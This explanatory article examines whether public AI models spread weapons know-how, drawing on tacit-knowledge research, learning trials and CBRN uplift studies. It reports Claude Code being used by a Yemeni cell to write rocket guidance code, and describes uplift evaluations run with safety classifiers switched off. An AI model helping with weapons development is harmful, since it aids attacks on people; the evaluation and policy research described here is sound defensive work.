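# Know-how transfer through public AI interfaces as a proliferation risk

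## What is know-how, and how has it spread weapons before?

Know-how transfer through public AI interfaces occurs when a deployed AI model passes practical ability to someone its developer did not intend to serve. The recipient may be a person who learns from the model's answers or a rival developer who trains another model on them, which is called distillation. Such transfer is a proliferation risk because it could spread dangerous capabilities to actors who did not have them.

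Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a recent case of their misuse in its *Threat intelligence report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a cell in northern Yemen was running three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers to develop guidance and control code. They then test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Anthropic did not name the group, though CNN took the description to point to the Houthi rebels. All of this rests on Anthropic's own account, which nobody outside the company can verify, as a user of the social network X quoted in The National (2026) complained.

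The cell in Yemen needed only a public interface to use Claude, meaning a chat product or programming interface (API) that lets outsiders query a model without holding its files. The most important of those files contain the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Claude's answers may have given the cell some of the skill of the engineers it lacked. It is hard to tell how much from one failed test, since rockets fail for many reasons besides bad software.

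### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Know-how is the practical ability to make something work, as distinct from the materials, the equipment or a written description. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and that perhaps nobody could. Their example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which no parent teaches from a list of instructions. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation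 of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, starts from that line.

Some know-how is unwritten because its owners never bothered to record it, or preferred not to, and a good enough answer to a question might supply it. Other know-how is a skill of hand and eye that perhaps nobody could write down, and no answer would help much with that.

Which knowledge is tacit and which is explicit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a laboratory worker today needs only training on the machine.

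Much of this know-how is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and harmful or military uses, which complicates arms control. Dennis observes that most efforts against proliferation target raw materials and the technology for making them, because inspectors and spies can find these and governments can seize or sabotage them. A skilled person is harder to intercept. Dennis writes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach the manufacture of specialised electronics, even though the United States had set up programmes to keep such people from selling their skills. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the nuclear-weapon states to "assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make a bomb, and assistance can include advice. Export-control law also covers technical information as well as equipment.

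### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Some of the best early evidence that skill travels with people comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. The equipment was fairly ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, then did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

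Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period. One British group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up without knowing why it failed.

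Part of the trouble was that competing laboratories concealed details. A member of the Canadian team told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Even scientists who wanted to help often could not, because they did not know which details mattered. A later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, gives the example of a heavy capacitor that has to sit close to an electrode. Builders who had seen a working laser made a metal frame to hold it there. Builders who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy. This made the connecting lead too long, and the laser failed even though the diagram was correct.

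Practitioners could also mislead. One source laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

How far this generalises is uncertain. Collins chose a new, experimental field that he thought probably suited his thesis unusually well, and he did not claim that a laboratory could never succeed from publications alone. By the time he wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory had set out to build from it, and began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

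### Could the bomb be forgotten?

Twenty years later, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. If they do, the paper argued, the common belief that nobody can uninvent them is partly wrong. The physics would survive in textbooks, but designers' and builders' skills would die with them unless they trained successors. After a long enough halt in design and production (the paper suggests two generations), anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it rather than copy it.

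The founders of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos badly underestimated how hard it would be to build a bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that it would be easy once the fissile material existed. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought the theoretical problems needed three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. Within about three years the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

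MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the work still required judgment. Newcomers learned it by working beside senior colleagues, and took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook and found that he could not. MacKenzie is a little suspicious of this testimony, which is fair, because the designers were trying to prevent a ban on nuclear tests at the time and it suited them to claim that only experienced people could do the work.

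That objection applies less to the history of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union received a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it, and set out to copy it. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that the stolen information did not substantially reduce the experiments his team had to do. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with scientists who had been at Los Alamos, and it too took longer than the Americans had.

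These comparisons are suggestive, but each has a second explanation. The Soviet team had to wait for plutonium, and producing it meant building an atomic industry in a country wrecked by the war, so missing skill alone does not explain the four years. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents and still saw its first two tests fail in 1953, but it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, although most of those programmes had little personal contact with an earlier successful team. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts rather strongly against the thesis.

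The two sociologists therefore qualify their conclusion. Later builders know at least that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is, and they can draw relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional military work. The sociologists also conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in the research rules out a crude device that people prepared to take short cuts could assemble fairly quickly. Dennis calls the lack of skill a "show slower", and his summary seems about right. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but a state with time, resources and determination will probably succeed.

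### Why biological programmes disappointed

Know-how seems most likely to be the bottleneck in biology, because living material is hard to work with reliably and does not require a uranium industry. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that it is. The book judges a weapons programme by how well it creates scientific and technical knowledge and passes it on, which depends on such things as how managers organise the work and whether people at one stage talk to people at the next. The large American and Soviet programmes struggled with this despite their resources. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article of the same title describes the same constraints in small programmes, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with the nerve agent sarin in 1995.

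On her account, secrecy makes all of this worse, because a covert team has to divide its people into compartments and avoid outside experts, when learning requires contact with both colleagues and experts. If she is right, weapons programmes were short of skill, not documents or money. But *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson's study of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, gives more weight to politics, since leaders' decisions can shape which agents a programme works on and how it does its research, testing and production.

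The cult Aum Shinrikyo had some success with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. A study of the cult, which *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* discusses, suggested that biological weapons demand more tacit knowledge, whereas a trained chemist might manage to make a chemical weapon after reading the relevant documentation. Not everyone accepts this contrast. Collins has argued that even using a bread machine with an instruction manual takes tacit knowledge. If so, nearly every task involves some, and it is more useful to ask how much a particular task needs and how quickly a newcomer can acquire it.

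The barrier may be wearing away. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, agree that discussions of state and terrorist programmes often neglect tacit knowledge. But they call the concept slippery and argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* disputes a stronger claim, common in policy circles, that advances in the biosciences "de-skill" biology until almost anyone can do it, and treats several of the assumptions behind that claim as myths. PCR shows that de-skilling does happen to particular techniques, but a whole weapon requires much more than one technique.

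Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a podcast interview that AI does not change this, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to deal with (summarised by her employer, George Mason University, 2024). She was speaking about the tools of early 2024, so her answer is best read as a prediction that experiments could test.

### Training offered and designs sold

A spy carried the secrets in the Soviet case, but governments have also shared nuclear know-how deliberately. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations what became Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology and trained foreign scientists and engineers in return for promises of peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended this bargain to all its members. It bans them from helping anyone build a bomb, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange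 of scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes. But people trained to run a reactor or handle its fuel keep that knowledge whatever their government decides. According to Dennis, India and Israel both seem to have applied knowledge from their civilian programmes to weapons.

Scholars disagree about how much this help contributed to the result, as the debate over India shows. Steven Flank, whose work Dennis discusses, held that India's nuclear researchers first tried to attach themselves to the country's agricultural sector and turned to the military when that failed. If so, foreign aid tied to farming might have kept them on peaceful work. George Perkovich and others reply that the researchers wanted a bomb from the start, which would mean that civilian assistance mostly helped people who already intended to build one. Counting how many recipients of civilian training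 later sought weapons would not settle the matter, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign up for the training.

The network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, by contrast, sold know-how illicitly. According to news reports, Khan learned about uranium enrichment while working at Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took that knowledge home to Pakistan. China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's work, since the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the device. Khan later promised Libya a turn-key system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anybody in Libya could have used it, and points out that the country would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble it. No such system seems ever to have gone into operation.

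The experience Khan gained at Urenco seems to have helped Pakistan far more than the designs and equipment he sold helped Libya. But there are too few cases, and the countries differ too much, to conclude that training spreads weapons and blueprints do not.

A public AI model resembles a blueprint in some ways and a human expert in others. It delivers only words, code or pictures, it cannot guide anyone's hands, and a stranger can consult it. But it also lets the learner describe what went wrong and ask again, which is roughly what the laser builders did when they telephoned one another. It might also suit a covert group that dares not approach a human expert, the kind of group that Ouagrham-Gormley expects to struggle. However, Collins's respondents described two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. A language model has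 likewise been trained on many particulars but has never built a laser. This leaves the question of whether a conversation with a model can supply what a document could not.

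## How can a model's answers make a person more capable?

Suppose a home baker follows a sourdough recipe and gets a flat, gummy loaf. The recipe can't help, because it only describes a bake that goes right. So the baker tells a chatbot what went into the dough, how long it stood and what came out. The reply says that the dough probably had too little time to ferment, and includes a question about the temperature of the kitchen, which was 17 degrees. The baker then gets advice to leave the next dough several hours longer and judge it by how much it has grown rather than by the clock. The second loaf rises but spreads sideways. The baker reports this too, and the next reply covers the flour and the shaping.

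In each round of this exchange, the user describes a goal or a failure, the model offers a diagnosis and something to change, and the user tries it and reports back. The laser builders went through the same loop by telephone with another person.

The baker could have found every fact with a search engine, but someone who doesn't know that bakers call this fault "underproofing" will search for "gummy bread" and get a dozen possible causes. Separate pages cover cold kitchens and wholemeal flour. The model can combine these facts, apply them to one kitchen, and change its advice when the second loaf fails in a new way. Changing its advice is probably the most useful of these, since someone using a search engine has to work out what the new failure means.

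Some evidence suggests that joining facts matters more than finding them. *SAGE* (2026) tested AI agents that search the web to answer research questions. On short questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash made nearly twice as many searches as OpenAI's GPT-5, and an agent called DR Tulu returned 37 references on average, but both did substantially worse than GPT-5. The stronger models seemed to benefit from splitting the question up well and choosing the right evidence. *SAGE* tested question answering, which is easier than helping a novice who may describe the problem incorrectly.

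A model can troubleshoot only from what the user reports, and a novice may leave out the detail that matters. A laser builder whose capacitor sat on the bench would probably not have mentioned the length of the connecting lead, because nothing in the circuit diagram showed that it was important. A good adviser might ask about it, but only if the adviser knows that the length of a lead can cause trouble.

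The model can also misdiagnose a problem, but this does little harm if the next attempt is quick and cheap and failures are easy to see. Computer code meets these conditions very well, because a programmer can run it and see an error message within seconds. Baking another loaf of bread takes a day. A rocket test takes far longer and costs far more, and a crash may leave little evidence to report to the model.

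A trial with learners of programming offers weak evidence that explanation works better when learners can also try things and make mistakes. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a plain chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, and a system that combined guidance with a workbench where learners ran, tested and repaired their own code. Of those with the workbench, 36.8% mastered both test problems, against 17.6% with the plain chatbot and 11.1% with the chatbot teacher. However, the groups look small (seven learners out of nineteen would give 36.8%), and the average scores of 68.0, 61.5 and 49.8 had very wide spreads.

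### Kept skill, finished products and rented labour

A baker can get a skill, a finished product or ongoing help from a model, depending on how the conversation goes. A baker who learns to judge dough by eye has a skill, and one who has the model write a small program that calculates fermentation times from the room temperature has a finished product. The skill and the program would remain if the provider closed the baker's account. A baker who asks the model before every bake and follows its suggestions has only its ongoing help, and would lose it when the account closed.

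The same distinction applies to the cell in Yemen that used Claude to develop rocket guidance code. If Anthropic closed the account, the cell would keep any code it had saved but lose Claude's help in working out why the test failed, unless it found another account. Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports whether its members also learned enough to do that work themselves.

A finished product still needs maintenance. Someone has to update code when the parts around it change and find the fault when it stops working. A user who can't do this has a product that works only until something goes wrong. However, a user who relies on a model for this work may find it easy to replace. They can switch to another provider or download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can obtain, which no provider can cut off by closing an account.

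Still, the distinction shows the limits of what a provider can undo. Closing an account cuts off future help but doesn't remove a skill the user already has, and skill is the hardest of these things to trace or seize. So it matters a good deal whether people learn when they work with a model.

### Do people learn from a model?

People who get answers from a model often learn less than they would have without it. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in their mathematics classes and then took it away (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025).

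The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish school, held over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but with instructions that listed the correct solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

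Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, who had never had a model. This was a real but not enormous drop of 0.054 from an average of 0.321 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group.

GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain why students learned less. When Bastani and colleagues compared problems, they found that its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they used the tool as a crutch. Students with GPT Base also did not notice that they had learned less.

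The pattern is similar among professional programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

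The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it in its summary. Both groups could search the web, so the difference comes from the model itself. The result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since it sells such assistants.

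Programmers who had the assistant finished more often but gained less skill. All 26 of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes dealing with it.

The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code does not work. The typical programmer without AI hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by running into errors and fixing them unaided. This fits the older evidence on tacit knowledge, in which people learned from failed attempts as well as from instructions.

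Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly had it check and repair their code, averaged 24% and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes.

That last group used something very close to the advice loop and learned the least. Four people are far too few to rely on, and weaker programmers may have been the ones who kept asking. But a plausible explanation is that most of the know-how lies in the diagnosis, which the model supplies in the loop. The user carries out the repair and may end up with a working program without understanding why it works.

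*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after only about ten minutes of AI help. In the first experiment, participants worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then solved three more alone. Those who had used the model got 57% of these right, against 73% for the rest. But the screening may have left weaker participants in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

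The loss was concentrated among the 61% of people with access to the model who said they mainly asked it for answers. Those who asked for hints solved 76% of the problems, the same as the control group. The participants also had little reason to learn, since their pay did not depend on correct answers.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with these trials. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) drew on millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent and how much they learned. The study was observational, so other changes over those years may explain some of these declines.

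*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is the main evidence on the other side. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay about it. One group could use ChatGPT or any similar tool, while the other had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. On a test immediately afterwards, without any aids, the second group scored 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap of that size could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.068).

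The AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. They found no violations a week later. Their result is not an outlier, since they calculate a small average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) across 14 other studies. However, many studies in this field test chatbots adapted for teaching, while ordinary chat products are closer to GPT Base.

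These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the undergraduates who used AI had it explain things to them. About one in eleven had it do the work, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. When the same students wrote a second essay without AI a week later, that advantage was gone. An earlier study of consultants doing data analysis, which Shen and Tamkin summarise, called this kind of help an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had the AI.

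A person who uses a model as a tutor probably learns from it, perhaps somewhat more than from a search engine, while someone who has it do the work for them learns less. Someone with a strong motive can choose to use it as a tutor. The students and programmers in these trials mostly had weak motives, and the trials lasted between ten minutes and a few class sessions. None tested a manual skill, or what someone might learn in a year of regular use.

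The poor learning results are only partly reassuring. A group that wants a working device may not care whether its members learn anything. If the model can do the whole task, as it often can with code, the group can just use the finished product. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write and run code with little human involvement to teach their users even less than a chatbot does, though such tools would presumably get more done. Weak learning matters much more when the model cannot do the task and a person has to carry it out by hand.

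### Ten steps in a row

Most practical projects consist of many steps, all of which have to work. In a hypothetical ten-step project, a novice who gets each step right 70% of the time has a 2.8% chance of getting all ten right (0.7 to the tenth power). If advice modestly improves the success rate at each step, to 80%, the chance of getting all ten right rises to 10.7%, nearly four times as high.

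Now suppose that one of the ten steps is hands-on, that the novice succeeds at it 10% of the time, and that no advice improves those odds. The novice's overall chance of success then can't exceed 10%, even if the model's help makes the other nine steps certain.

| Success at each step that advice can improve | Total if advice can improve all ten steps | Total if one hands-on step stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
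| 70% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Even with the hands-on step, raising the chance of success on each of the other steps from 70% to 80% makes the whole project more than three times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success only rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement a model brings over the resources people would otherwise use. A project with threefold uplift can still fail nearly every time, though that uplift can matter a great deal if many groups are trying.

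The figures in the table assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. In real projects they seldom are, because the same people carry out every step. Suppose 70% of groups are competent and get everything right, while the other 30% get everything wrong. Each step still succeeds 70% of the time, but so does the whole project. Raising the share of competent groups to 80% would then raise the project's success rate only from 70% to 80%. To the extent that the same groups succeed or fail at every step, multiplying the steps' success rates exaggerates both how hard the project is and how much advice multiplies the chance of success.

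The 10% ceiling holds even if the steps are not independent, because a project cannot succeed more often than its hardest step does.

The calculation also assumes one attempt at each step, which leaves out the most important part of the advice loop, the novice's ability to see that a step has failed and try again. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time and the novice can retry a failed step once, each step succeeds 91% of the time, and the chance of completing every step rises from 2.8% to 39%. This is a much larger increase than the one from better advice on the first attempt.

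Repetition can also make a hands-on step less of a barrier. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance of at least one success. But attempts are independent only if the cause of failure varies from one to the next. Someone who fails for a reason they do not understand will probably fail for the same reason again, as the British group did with its exact copy of a working laser. The loop can help by suggesting something different to try. It helps less when each attempt uses up scarce material, or when a fault in the third step shows up only after the tenth. The ceiling therefore holds only if the 10% is the chance of getting the step right within all the attempts the group can make.

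### What text cannot supply

A model can tell the baker which flour to buy, but the baker still has to buy it and needs an oven. Advice can't create materials or equipment, though it might help a user manage with less or decide which of two machines is worth the money.

Manual skill is the less obvious limit. The model can write that a dough should feel soft and slightly tacky, but this means little to someone who has never handled a good one. The baker has to make several doughs and compare them. The model may shorten this practice by pointing out what to notice, but none of the learning trials above shows how much time this would save.

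Pictures partly overcome this limit. Many chat products now accept photographs, which can include details the user didn't know to mention. If one of the laser builders had been able to send a picture of the bench, an adviser who knew about leads might have spotted the long one at once. Video adds movement and timing, so it could show that the baker handles the dough too roughly or stops too early, but neither photographs nor video can convey how hard to press. Pictures could raise the table's figure for the hands-on step above 10%, but there seems to be no good basis for saying by how much.

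An automated laboratory would change more, because the customer sends written instructions and machines do the handling. A step that used to need a trained hand then needs correct instructions, which a language model might be able to write. PCR machines made this change for one technique. If automation made it for many, the ceiling in the calculation would rise for the techniques the machines could do well. However, the customer would again be hiring labour, this time from a company with a physical address, which can ask what an order is for and refuse it.

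Robots may eventually make practical experience easier to pass on. *HarnessPAI* (2026) describes a robot control system that records each problem the robot meets and the repair that solved it, and links the record to working code. It files these records under basic actions such as grasping, carrying and placing. When the robot gets a new task, such as opening a drawer, it can draw on repairs from earlier tasks that involved the same actions. The system is for robots in general, and laboratory work may well prove harder than opening a drawer. But much of what the laser builders could learn only by visiting or telephoning one another was what goes wrong and how to fix it. This system stores that kind of knowledge in files that anyone with a copy and a suitable robot could use.

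## How much does access raise what people can do in dangerous fields?

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a task that resembles part of the work, such as answering questions about virology, writing a plan or keeping harmless cells alive.

How much a model appears to help depends heavily on what the comparison group has. Comparing people who have a model with people who have nothing overstates the benefit, because a real novice has a search engine. Most uplift studies therefore give everyone the internet and only one group a model. The result also depends on who takes part. A model might help an undergraduate a great deal and a professor hardly at all, or the reverse if only the professor can tell its good advice from its bad.

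The first controlled studies found that access to a language model made little difference. In January 2024 the American research institute RAND reported on 15 teams that had planned a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and some also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64). In the same month OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but gains of that size could easily have been due to chance. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

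### Better answers on paper

By 2025 models were doing very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published that year, tests whether a model can give the kind of practical help a virologist might give a colleague whose experiment has failed. It has 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test covers laboratory methods with potential dual-use relevance but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to complete a harmful project.

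Experts averaged about 22% on the test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model of the time did better than 94% of them, even within their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The results above compare a model with experts. Zhang and colleagues instead studied novices using models by turning this test and seven others into an uplift study. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Participants with access could consult several models from mid-2025, including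 OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which put them above the experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. The comparison with experts is less reliable than the one between novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

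In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% when they used models, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The paper says they were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that wording. However, 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one.

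The baseline score, from novices with only the internet, was also very low. To get a question right in the virology test, a person has to mark every true statement in a list of four to ten and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a list of four right about 6% of the time and a list of ten almost never. These novices may therefore have done little better than guessing, and almost any competent help would multiply such a low score.

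Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Some participants evidently did worse than the model would have done without them. It is hard to say that know-how reached them, since a person who copies a correct answer may understand none of it. The ten people who switched between conditions had plenty of practice with models, but they still averaged about 5% on the virology questions they had to answer without one. The questions were different each time, so this is only weak evidence that they had learned little.

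Access to models did not help on a long virology design task, where people with the internet scored 58.2% and people with models 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper, and think this turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the models' value in the other tests may come from finding and interpreting the right source. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help.

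In the study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that providers use to prevent misuse). This is less alarming than it sounds, because participants whose questions never triggered a refusal would also give no such indication, and at least one of the tests excludes the most hazardous material by design.

The UK government's AI Security Institute describes a similar gain in written work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). People without a scientific background tried to write a protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for a virology experiment. Those who used frontier models, the most capable available at the time, had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the success rates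 behind this ratio. The same ratio could mean a rise from one person in ten to about one in three, or from half to more than four in five.

A correct protocol is only one part of a project. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, asked 527 people with little relevant training to write whole plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved a model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

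Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift. The experts also rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 68% of radiological cases and 69% of chemical ones, yet the chemical plans did not improve enough to meet the standard. A model's expertise is therefore a poor measure of uplift, because even excellent instruction adds little if users can learn the same material nearly as well from the internet.

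The weak result in biology is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, and Amazon's standard was too demanding to detect a modest gain. A plan also has to work at every stage from obtaining materials onwards, while a test question has one right answer. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores reflect what experts thought would happen. Amazon says it changed the model before wider release, and that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

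### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Between late June and late August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

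Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring out liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together these imitate the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks or the equipment. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as many times as they liked.

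Seventy-seven of them were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The classifiers that normally block dangerous requests were switched off, so the trial tested the models' capabilities rather than the help an ordinary customer would get. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

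The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Nine successes provide very little evidence about how models affect success rates. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

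Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with models. Because far fewer succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore does not prove that models gave no help.

People with models had higher success rates in four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without. That difference is significant, but it is one of several comparisons and leaves out everyone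 who gave up.

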